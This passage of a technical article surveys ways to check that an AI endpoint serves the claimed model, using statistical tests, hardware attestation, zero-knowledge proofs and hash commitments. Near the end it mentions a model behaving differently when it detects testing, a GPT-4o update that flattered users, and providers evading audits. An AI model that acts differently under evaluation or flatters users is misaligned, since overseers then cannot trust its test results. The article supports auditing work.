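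4. Shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recompute the MMD each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value as large as the real one, reject H₀.

Suppose two answers from the same source match in six positions on average, and two answers from different sources match in five. The MMD is then 6 + 6 − 2 × 5 = 2, before scaling. If both sources were the same model, the MMD would be close to zero.

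In simulations with five open models, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed models and models with a hidden watermark in their text. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, a difference few users would care about. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it detected every swap between different models except for some pairs within the Llama family, where its power fell to about 75%.

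Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Llama model on computer code and applied the test to its continuations of Wikipedia articles. After 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time. Fine-tuning on one subject can therefore detectably change a model's answers about another.

In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints that nine companies ran for four Llama models. They used a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%, repeated each test ten times, and accepted either 16-bit or 32-bit weights as correct. Eleven endpoints failed. If all 31 had served the correct weights, fewer than one would have failed by chance on average.

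Perplexity accounted for four of the failures and Amazon for three. Measured by the MMD, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity's answers were unusually repetitive. In one example, three continuations of a book reference all named the same publisher and year, while the reference model's varied. A lower temperature could produce that pattern with Meta's weights, so the result doesn't prove that Perplexity had swapped the model.

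All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded that company, and the published code and method let others repeat the comparison.

Cai and colleagues got weaker results from the same test. Its power to detect 8-bit copies of smaller models stayed below 20%, and it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from an 8-bit copy of a larger Llama model. Gao and colleagues' median also covers 4-bit copies and watermarks, which may be easier to detect.

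### Ranking one answer among many

The MMD test needs several answers to each prompt, which is a drawback if an auditor wants to use many different prompts. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) needed only one answer to each prompt from the endpoint, which they compared with 100 answers from their own copy of the model.

Each answer gets a score for how predictable its words are. At every position, the reference model lists possible next tokens from most to least probable, and the score is the average logarithm of the chosen token's place in that list. The endpoint's answer is then ranked by score among the 100 reference answers, and the rank is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If both come from the same model, every rank is equally likely. Ranks that cluster near 0 or 1 suggest that the endpoint is running a different model.

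To measure the pile-up, they sorted the ranks from n prompts, r₁ to rₙ, and computed the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

The fractions are where evenly spread ranks would fall, so a large ω² means an uneven spread.

Zhu and colleagues sent 100 queries to the endpoint and measured each test's average power, or chance of detecting a swap, across substitution rates from 0% to 100%. For 4-bit copies, the rank test averaged 0.64 for a Llama model, 0.59 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma. The MMD test averaged 0.63, 0.50 and 0.21 for the same models. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit copies, where the rank test scored 0.05 for Gemma and Mistral, the same as flagging 5% of endpoints at random. Hidden system prompts that weakened a model's refusals were much easier to detect, with averages of 0.86 to 0.90.

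A trivial difference in output can cause an alarm. In a trial on commercial endpoints, the MMD test flagged a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face every time because the host dropped the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. When the researchers restored the space, the rate fell to 21%. The rank test had flagged the endpoint only 19% of the time.

### Token probabilities and changes over time

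Some APIs return the text along with the model's probabilities for the most likely next tokens. This gives an auditor far more information per query, since a small change in the weights can shift a probability without changing the chosen token.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent endpoints the single letter "x" and requested one token in reply. They recorded the logarithms of the returned probabilities, which fluctuate even when nothing has changed, and averaged them over repeated queries. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the averages for token i in two periods, and k is the number of tokens, the test statistic is

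S = (1/k) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

As with the MMD, shuffling the samples shows how large S would be by chance. In tests on small open models, the method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, monitoring a model hourly with this method would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the MMD test.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. Using a strict threshold, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them affecting open-weight models. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They also asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it made changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. No provider confirmed a change of weights, and the method can't distinguish a change of weights from a change of hardware or software. One suspected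 change at the host Chutes was probably a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens.

The main obstacle is that many endpoints don't return these probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. Cai and colleagues judged the probabilities the strongest software evidence available, but not accurate enough to settle every case.

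*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for endpoints that return only text. It uses prompts for which two candidates for the first output token are almost equally likely. At a very low temperature, a tiny change in the model then has a large effect on which token appears. If the gap between the two tokens' raw scores moves from 0 to 0.02, the favoured token's probability rises from 50% to 88% at a temperature of 0.01, but only to 50.5% at a temperature of 1.

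The researchers found such prompts by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those whose first output token varied. On most commercial endpoints this took fewer than 1,500 requests. Monitoring then cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods. They tried the method on 131 endpoints serving 78 models.

Both monitoring methods can use an endpoint's own past behavior as the reference, so they work for closed models. But they can only detect changes made after monitoring began. Someone who started monitoring Maverick on its release day would have seen no change, because Meta had used the experimental version before that.

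### Allowing for honest differences between hosts

Hosts choose their own temperatures, default system prompts and penalties for repeated words, often without documenting them. An auditor who treats one configuration as the only correct one may accuse an honest host. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests an endpoint against a range of legitimate configurations.

The method relies on a difference between changing a model's settings and swapping the model. Changing the temperature makes all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, whereas swapping the model for a tenth of requests adds a few answers that look odd individually. The test has three steps.

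First, the auditor runs each answer through a copy of the claimed model and scores how surprising it is. A token's surprisal is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. If sₜ is the surprisal of token t, Hₜ its expected value and σₜ² its variance, the answer's score is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

The auditor then cancels out the host's settings by finding the temperature at which the scores for the whole batch are centred on zero, and counts the answers that still score above 3. The researchers ran the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and set the alarm threshold so that none would cause an alarm more than 5% of the time.

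If the scores followed a bell curve, an average of 0.3 out of 200 honest answers would score above 3. In practice, the thresholds ranged from five to eight such answers, because penalties and system prompts also produce odd answers. A 10% swap replaces about 20 of the 200 answers, so more than a quarter of those 20 may have to look odd before the test raises an alarm.

The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 ordinary endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. The researchers then mixed in answers from other models to measure how often the test detected a swap.

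| Claimed model | Substitute | Answers | Power at 5% swapped | 10% | 25% | 10%, with 400 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, outside host | Short | 9% | 33% | 73% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, outside host | Long | 19% | 69% | 98% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, developer's own platform | Long | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
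| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Short | 29% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Long | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*Power with 200 queries, except in the last column. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and long ones at most 400.*

Across the 16 combinations tested, the median power to detect a 10% swap with 200 queries was 99%. The test easily detected models from other companies but could miss the previous release of the same model, which is a natural choice of substitute if the host is already running it. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and used two to eight minutes of graphics processor time.

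When Mei and colleagues required the rank and MMD tests to tolerate the same range of settings, neither test detected any of the 10% swaps on short answers. The researchers had adapted both tests themselves and gave the MMD test only two answers per prompt from each side. But the MMD test also failed to detect either of two substitutes in a separate check on Qwen with ten answers per prompt. A test with high power against a single reference may therefore lose most of that power when it has to allow for the different settings honest hosts use.

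The results depend heavily on which configurations the test treats as legitimate. If those had not included the repetition penalties, the test would have flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 27% of the time on short answers. Another Qwen host adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it 79% of the time on short answers and 99% on long ones. That host had disclosed the prompt, so the flags were evidence of changed behaviour but not of deception.

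### Moonshot's checks on companies that host Kimi

Developers of open-weight models have their own reason to check other companies' endpoints, because a badly run copy harms the model's reputation. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, found that customers got inconsistent results when Kimi K2 used tools, for example to search the web or run code.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the results with those from the official API. One measure is whether the model calls a tool on the same requests. If both systems call a tool TP times, only the host does so FP times, and only the official API does so FN times, then

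F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The other measure is the share of the host's tool calls that have the required format.

| Model and host, 15 November 2025 | Agreement on when to call a tool (F1) | Correctly formatted calls |
|---|---|---|
| K2 Thinking, official API | 76% on average against itself | 100% |
| K2 Thinking, Fireworks | At least 73% | 100% |
| K2 Thinking, Together | At least 73% | 85% |
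| K2 Thinking, NovitaAI | 72% | 96% |
| K2 Thinking, Chutes | 68% | 83% |
| K2 0905, official API | 84% on average against itself | 100% |
| K2 0905, Together | At least 80% | 72% |
| K2 0905, Groq | 70% | 100% |
| K2 0905, Nebius | 51% | 84% |

Repeated runs of K2 Thinking on the official API agree only 76% of the time because the model's output varies from run to run. Moonshot therefore accepts anything above 73% for that model and 80% for K2 0905. NovitaAI's 72% is just below the K2 Thinking threshold, whereas Nebius made only 644 tool calls with K2 0905 when the official API made 1,274. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it competes with these hosts, but it has published the test software and half of the test requests so that a host can check its own result.

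A host can get a low score even when it runs the genuine model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that when an engineer ran the genuine K2 0905 weights on vLLM, a widely used serving program, only 218 tool calls were valid, compared with 1,286 on the official API. The main cause was that the software left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the user's text instead of answering it. Fixing this and another formatting fault raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000.

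Most of the remaining errors occurred because the model called tools that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's API has a component that prevents this, which vLLM lacked. In Moonshot's table, vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, produced correctly formatted calls 76% and 73% of the time with K2 0905. Four commercial hosts, including Together, scored between 72% and 73%. They probably had the right weights but not this component.

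When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, it made the tool-calling test part of a set of six checks. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many complaints about benchmark scores had come from wrong sampling settings. The new set checks those settings first and also covers images, long answers and coding. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to models so they can fix faults before customers encounter them. MiniMax, another AI developer, publishes a similar tool for its M2 model.

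### Testing a leaderboard entry

The same statistics could check whether an anonymous Arena entry is the model that its developer later released. Arena has the entry's answers, and in Maverick's case it published more than 2,000 battles. Visitors write their own prompts, so most prompts appear only once, which rules out the MMD test. A simple version of the rank test would work:

1. Pick 200 opening prompts at random from the log, along with the anonymous entry's answers.
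2. Send each prompt to the released model nine times, with the system prompt and settings that Arena used.
3. Count how often the logged answer is the longest of the ten, breaking ties at random.

If all ten answers come from the same system, the logged one has a one-in-ten chance of being the longest. Across 200 such comparisons, it should be the longest about 20 times, typically give or take four. An auditor who raises an alarm at 29 or more will raise a false one about 3% of the time. If the anonymous entry is wordier and its answer is the longest 15% of the time, the auditor will detect the difference about 60% of the time. If its answer is the longest 30% of the time, an alarm is almost certain. The test requires 1,800 new answers, which would cost about $11 at 500 tokens each and $12 per million tokens.

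An auditor can measure answer length without access to the model's weights, but two models can write equally long answers that differ in other ways. The auditor could also count bold text, emoji or particular phrases, with a stricter threshold to allow for the extra tests. For an open-weight model such as Maverick, Zhu and colleagues' predictability score would be more sensitive.

A match would show that the two systems behave alike on Arena's prompts, as measured by the chosen features. This would be good evidence that the Arena score applies to the released model. It would not prove that the weights are identical, or that both systems respond alike to dangerous requests, which are rare on Arena.

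A mismatch could come from different weights, but it could also come from the system prompt, the temperature or a fault in the serving software. An auditor could try each of the developer's recommended settings, and if none reproduced the logged answers, different weights would become the more likely explanation. The auditor would also need a random sample of the log. If Arena had published mostly battles that the entry won, the entry's answers would look longer than they usually are, because longer answers tend to win.

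Arena itself could run a better test. Before release, it could send 25 fixed prompts to the anonymous endpoint ten times each and save the answers, then do the same with the released model. This would take 500 queries, require no access to weights, and give Arena a way to enforce its rule that an early-release model must be "identical" to the final one. The near-tied prompts would be too sensitive for this purpose, because moving the model to new hardware could trigger an alarm without affecting any votes. The size of the MMD would be more useful, particularly if Arena compared it with the difference between two runs of the same endpoint.

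### What the tests can miss

Closed models are the hardest case, because only the developer has the weights. An outsider can check a reseller by comparing its answers with those from the official API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the MMD test this way on three unofficial services, and one service's versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini failed the test on both mathematics and science questions. But the official API can't show whether the developer released the model it had evaluated. To check that, an outsider needs saved answers from the evaluated version, which usually only the developer, a leaderboard or an outside tester has.

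A change that matters for safety may also affect very few answers. If a model behaves differently on one prompt in a thousand, 200 random prompts have only an 18% chance of including such a case. Fine-tuning can leave traces in unrelated answers, as Gao and colleagues found, but methods that alter the model less are harder to detect. A safety filter may leave no trace on ordinary prompts, since it acts only when it detects a sensitive request. An auditor testing refusals therefore has to include prompts that the model should refuse.

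All these tests also depend on the provider treating an auditor like any other customer. A provider that recognises an audit can pass it without serving the same model to everyone else. Ordinary-looking prompts and anonymous accounts make audits harder to recognise, but Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test available to users was reliable against a determined provider. They saw more promise in trusted hardware, which requires the provider's cooperation.

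## Can a developer prove which model it is running?

A developer can give strong evidence of which model it is running without publishing the weights, but each method has a drawback. Secure hardware can sign a statement of what it has loaded. This slows a busy server by only a few percent, but it requires trust in the chip's manufacturer. A mathematical proof does not require that trust, but it takes tens of times as much computation as producing the answer. Rerunning a sample of answers takes little computation, but the checker needs a copy of the weights. All three methods work best when the developer has published a fingerprint of the model in advance.

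### A hash as a commitment

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, a change to a single weight produces an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A developer that publishes the hash of its model's weights commits to that file without revealing the weights. If it later shows an auditor a different file and calls it the original, the hashes won't match.

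However, a hash does not show which model an endpoint runs, because a developer could publish the hash of one model and serve another. Asking the endpoint for its hash wouldn't help, since a program can send back any string. A signature has the same weakness. *AEX* (2026) proposes a signed statement that ties each API request to its response, which would make it harder for a provider to deny sending an answer. But Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a signed receipt comes from the same party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

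A hash also covers only the files that went into it. Lim and Yong (2026) point out in *Seal, Then Sample* that a commitment binds "particular weights, not a marketing name". Someone still has to record which hash belongs to which product.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, or enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the machine's owner can't read or change it. Attestation lets a distant user check what is inside:

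1. When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads.
2. The hardware signs this hash with a secret key that nobody can extract from the chip.
3. The user checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key, then compares the hash with that of software they trust.

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which need their own attestation. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the main processor signs a report on the software it started, while the GPU creates a key at startup and certifies that key with an identity key built into the device. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems that also encrypt the links between GPUs, which matters because the largest models don't fit on a single GPU.

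The weights are often downloaded separately after startup, so the hardware's hash of the software doesn't cover them. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) solves this by including the expected hashes of the weights, tokenizer and configuration in the attested software, which loads only files that match them.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used attestation to connect a test result to the model that customers use. The developer sends the encrypted model to an enclave and an auditor sends the encrypted test, so neither has to show its files to the other. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model, test code and test data. The statement goes into a public log. When the developer later offers the model to customers, a second enclave checks the model's hash against the log and stops if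 it differs. Each answer then comes with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the test result.

The prototype ran a compressed 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B in Amazon's enclaves. It ran at 1.84 tokens a second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, while the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU ran at 202 tokens a second and cost $0.12 per 100,000. Most of this 48-fold cost difference came from using CPUs instead of a GPU, since the compressed model cost $2.61 on the same kind of CPU without an enclave.

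Attestation on a GPU adds far less overhead. Cai and colleagues served Llama 3 8B from an attested NVIDIA H100. With 64 simultaneous requests, it produced 943 tokens a second, 3% fewer than the 971 it produced without attestation. The first token took 16% longer to arrive. *From Models to Services* (2026) puts the slowdown on that generation of GPUs below 7% for most requests and near zero for larger models. It also notes that Apple already uses hardware attestation, together with published software images, in its Private Cloud Compute service.

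Users have to trust the manufacturer's keys and the chip's resistance to attack. Researchers have broken enclaves by methods such as measuring side effects of a computation or tampering with memory. Song adds that attestation designed for particular GPUs doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

Users also have to trust the attested software, because a genuine signature proves very little if that software can quietly forward requests to another computer. Cai and colleagues therefore call for open-source serving software and a way to verify model hashes. A developer that keeps its software secret could instead let an auditor inspect it and publish the approved hash.

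### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof replaces trust in a chip with mathematics. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, and then proves a statement of this form:

*There are weights W that match the commitment C, and running the model with W on prompt x gives answer y.*

To do this, the developer writes the model's calculation as a huge set of equations and commits to all the intermediate values. Random challenges then combine the equations into a few checks that a false calculation would almost certainly fail. The proof reveals nothing else about W.

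*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to published test scores. The developer proves that its model produced a set of benchmark answers, then publishes the score with the proofs and a hash of the model's weights. Customers get their own answers immediately and can later challenge the developer to prove that any one of them came from weights with the same hash. But the largest language model tested had only 250,000 weights, and one proof took 46 minutes.

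Two years later, Anthropic's FlashProve proved answers from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 401 billion weights, about 1.6 million times as many. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes FlashProve and presents a rival system that proves whole replies, including the random choice of each word.

| Work | Largest model | Reported cost | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 weights | 46 minutes per proof | Far too slow for a modern chatbot |
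| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | 71 to 93 times the time a standard server takes to read the same text | By default, checks one token per proof; doesn't check random sampling |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights | 41 to 50 times the time needed to compute the answer | Doesn't hide the weights |
| Lim and Yong | Llama 2 70B, 70 billion weights | 21 minutes to prove 5 of 163 parts | Leaves most parts unproved; doesn't hide the weights |
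| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-4B in a trial run | 450 seconds of GPU time for the smaller Qwen3-0.6B | By default, tolerates errors in just under half the work |

*Solberg and Song report the figures for FlashProve.*

Companies have also begun to sell such proofs. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes the launch of Attestable, a service that uses one H100 to prove that answers came from Google's Gemma 4 31B. The announcement gives speeds of 53 to 77 tokens a second but doesn't name the proof system, so outsiders can't check its security.

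Servers normally run models with floating-point numbers, and rounding can make the results change slightly with the order of additions. FlashProve and Sable avoid this problem by converting the model to exact whole-number arithmetic, but the conversion changes the model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks a different most likely token from the original at 14% of positions in a sample of Wikipedia text. FlashProve's version of Maverick differs from the 16-bit model at 7% to 9% of positions. A developer would therefore have to test and ship the converted model. If it shipped the original, the proof would apply to a similar but different model, which is the kind of mismatch the proof is meant to rule out.

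The conversion may reduce a model's ability only slightly. Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU and within 1.7 on GSM8K.

FlashProve-Next instead checks the server's own floating-point calculations, allowing a small error at each step. It proves only a random sample of the steps. Under its default settings, a provider that replaced just under half the tokens in every answer would still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would take about 6.6 times as much work.

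Lim and Yong also use sampling to save work. The developer first commits to the values passing between all the parts of the model, and only then learns which parts it has to prove. If b of M parts are false and the auditor picks s at random, the chance of catching at least one is

p = 1 − C(M − b, s) / C(M, s)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In their 70-billion-weight test, M was 161 and s was 3, because the auditor always checks the other two parts, which connect to the prompt and the answer. A single false part had a 1.9% chance of detection, and 80 false parts would have had an 88% chance.

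Sampling works well against a provider that runs a cheaper model to save money, because nearly every part would be false. A developer that wants better publicity might instead run the promised model in full and falsify one or two parts to produce a more attractive answer, which sampling would rarely catch.

Other schemes need much less computation but give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds by revealing a few randomly chosen intermediate values. Its security argument relies on different models producing clearly different values, and two variants with the same early training may not differ enough. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) report in *TensorCommitments* that their scheme adds less than 1% to the time Llama 2 takes to answer.

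Even a perfect proof does not establish how good or large the committed model is. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows how a provider could pad a small model with weights that do almost nothing, advertise it as a large one, and still produce valid proofs. This would cheat a customer who pays for size, but it would not affect a check that the shipped model is the one that was evaluated, because both would be the same padded model.

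### Recomputing a sample of answers

The third method is to run the model again and compare the results. Rounding is again a problem, because it often makes an honest rerun give a slightly different result. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen model produced 80 different answers in 1,000 runs of the same prompt, even though the software always picked the most likely token.

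*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal values instead of its words. Every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer and compresses them into 258 bytes. The checker runs the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model, which is much faster than generating the answer because the model can process all the tokens at once.

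TOPLOC uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. A computer stores each value as an exponent, which gives its scale, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average. Honest runs on different GPUs and software differed in at most 28 exponents. At least 67 differed when the researchers added a hidden instruction to praise tacos, and at least 125 when they swapped the model. The largest model they tested was Llama 3.1 70B. They expect slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect, which is a serious weakness when the goal is to tell apart a developer's own variants.

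TOPLOC also can't show that the claimed model generated the answer. A provider could generate an answer with a small model, then run the large model over it to produce a record that matches the large model.

DiFR closes this gap by fixing the randomness. To choose a token, the software adds random noise to each candidate's score and takes the highest total. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed, so a checker with the same seed and weights should choose the same token. In the DiFR experiments it did so more than 98% of the time. When the choices differ, the checker measures the gap:

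δ = (ℓ_c + T·g_c) − (ℓ_p + T·g_p)

Here ℓ is a token's score, g is its noise and T is the temperature. The subscript c marks the checker's choice and p marks the provider's. Rounding usually causes only small gaps, so the checker averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs on several kinds of hardware.

This was enough to identify 4-bit copies almost perfectly from 300 tokens, with no extra work for the provider. Detecting subtler changes took thousands of tokens. On the largest model tested, Qwen3-30B-A3B, differences between machines running the model as claimed hid a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1 when the checker used a simple average.

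*INTELLECT-2* (2025) used TOPLOC to check work done on untrusted contributors' computers while training a model. It checked a random sample of the results, up to 100 times faster than they had been produced, and penalised invalid ones. Contributors couldn't predict which results would be checked, so they had a reason to do all the work honestly.

For a closed model, the developer would have to give the checker its weights and any hidden prompts. It could give them to a trusted auditor or place the checker's copy in an attested enclave. With an enclave, only a few machines would need secure hardware, and they could check answers from servers that don't have it. But because the hardware would differ, the checker would have to allow for more variation in the answers even when the developer is honest.

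### From leaderboard test to public endpoint

Arena currently relies on a developer's written promise that the model tested early is the one it will release. Attestation could replace that promise with evidence. The first step would be to list everything that affects the model's answers.

| Part | What the developer commits to | What could go wrong if it were left out |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact files, at the precision served | The public could get another variant or a compressed copy |
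| System prompt | The text, and the rules for filling in details such as the date | Arena's voters could get a friendlier chatbot |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort and tools | The public version could think for less time |
| Filters | The filter programs and their thresholds | The public version could block requests that the tested one answered |
| Routing | The rules for choosing a model, and the hash of every model they can choose | A different model could answer some requests |
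| Serving software | The complete program | A change could degrade the answers or bypass the other checks |

The developer hashes each part together with a secret random number, called a salt, and then hashes the six results together:

hᵢ = H(saltᵢ, partᵢ)

C = H(h₁, h₂, …, h₆)

Without the salt, a rival could guess a short system prompt and confirm the guess by hashing it. The developer keeps the same salt for each part until that part changes, so that matching hashes indicate identical parts.

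Suppose a developer wants to test three variants on Arena and release one.

1. **Commit.** Before testing starts, the developer publishes a C for each variant, with its six hashes, in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards.
2. **Attest during testing.** The developer serves each variant from secure hardware. When Arena connects, it sends a new random number. The hardware signs a report containing that number, the variant's C and the key for the encrypted connection. The random number prevents the developer from reusing an old report. The key prevents it from showing a report from one machine while answering from another.
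3. **Publish the score.** Arena saves the reports with the votes and publishes C beside the score of the variant that the developer chooses to release.
4. **Attest in public.** The public endpoint produces the same kind of report for every connection. Customers' software can check it automatically and refuse to continue if it is missing or invalid.
5. **Compare.** A third party opens an ordinary account, collects reports from the public endpoint and compares them with Arena's. If the two values of C match, the score belongs to the model on sale. If they don't, the six hashes show which parts changed.

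Filters and routing need particular care because they can change an answer after the main model has written it. For example, an attestation of Claude Fable 5's weights alone would mislead a customer whose request had gone to an Opus model. The attested system therefore has to include the machine that sends the final answer and every machine that could have written or altered it. FlashProve-Next has the same problem and requires a separate commitment for content from other models.

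With Maverick, this comparison would have exposed the mismatch on launch day and shown whether Meta had changed the weights, the system prompt or both. Only the Arena version would have needed attestation. Meta published the weights of the released version, so anyone could have hashed them if Meta had also disclosed the salt.

An ordinary update would add a new entry to the log. If the developer tightened a filter a week after launch, the endpoint would report a new C with five of the six hashes unchanged. Arena could keep the old score and note that the filter had changed since the test. New weights would need a new listing and new votes. The developer could release an urgent security fix immediately, as long as it logged the fix, and testing could follow. During a gradual rollout, customers could check the report for each connection to see which version they were using.

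A harmless software fix and a complete replacement of the weights both produce a hash mismatch, so hashes can't show whether a change matters. A black-box test of the two versions would show how much their answers differ. For a compressed copy, Schnabl and colleagues offer a further check, in which an enclave compresses the original model and signs a statement linking the two files. This proves that the copy came from the original, but not that it behaves the same way.

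### What a matching commitment leaves unproved

If every signature is valid and every hash matches, the score came from the shipped model. The test may still have been poor, like the user trial of OpenAI's GPT-4o update that flattered users. A matching hash also doesn't show whether the developer trained the model on the test questions.

The log would show how many variants a developer had registered. If Arena refused to test unregistered variants, outsiders would know how many were candidates for each published score. But a developer could still compare hundreds of variants in its own tests and register only the best few. Attestation couldn't rule this out, because it only proves what a particular machine ran, and the developer could run those tests on other machines.

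The same model can also behave differently in testing and in use, because users' questions differ from the test questions or because the model detects that it is being tested. The safety results in a system card would still need the same scrutiny, but printing the relevant C beside each result would show which ones came from an earlier checkpoint.

### Are the costs and loss of secrecy worth it?

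Cost is a strong objection to proving every answer, but a weak one to the protocol above. Attestation on a GPU adds a few percent of overhead. Even mathematical proofs are affordable for a sample of answers. If a proof costs 50 times as much as an answer, proving one answer in 1,000 adds 5% to the computing bill. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-weight model at 6.4 cents, so proving every answer in a 3,000-vote test would cost about $190. The engineering work is probably the larger expense, especially for a company that serves one model on several kinds of chip.

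More seriously, some proofs leak information about the model. South and colleagues' proofs reveal its general architecture, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs like Sable's would reveal a closed model's weights. Such systems suit only open-weight models. FlashProve hides the weights, and FlashProve-Next is designed to hide the system prompt and hidden reasoning as well.

Rivals could use even a public log of hashes to see how often a developer changes its filters or how many variants it is testing. The developer could reveal less by publishing one combined hash for a batch of variants, then the individual hashes at launch. Customers would still learn about later updates, but they have a good claim to know when the product they are paying for changes.

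Secure hardware also encrypts the weights while the model is running, which can help keep them secret from the company that owns the servers. Schnabl and colleagues mention that the checks would also alert honest developers if they deployed the wrong version by mistake.

But all of this requires the developer's cooperation. *From Models to Services* points out that a customer can't switch on secure hardware in a provider's data centre, or check its attestation, unless the provider allows it. A developer that benefits from confusion between two versions has little reason to offer attestation voluntarily, so a leaderboard, a large customer or a regulator would probably have to require it.
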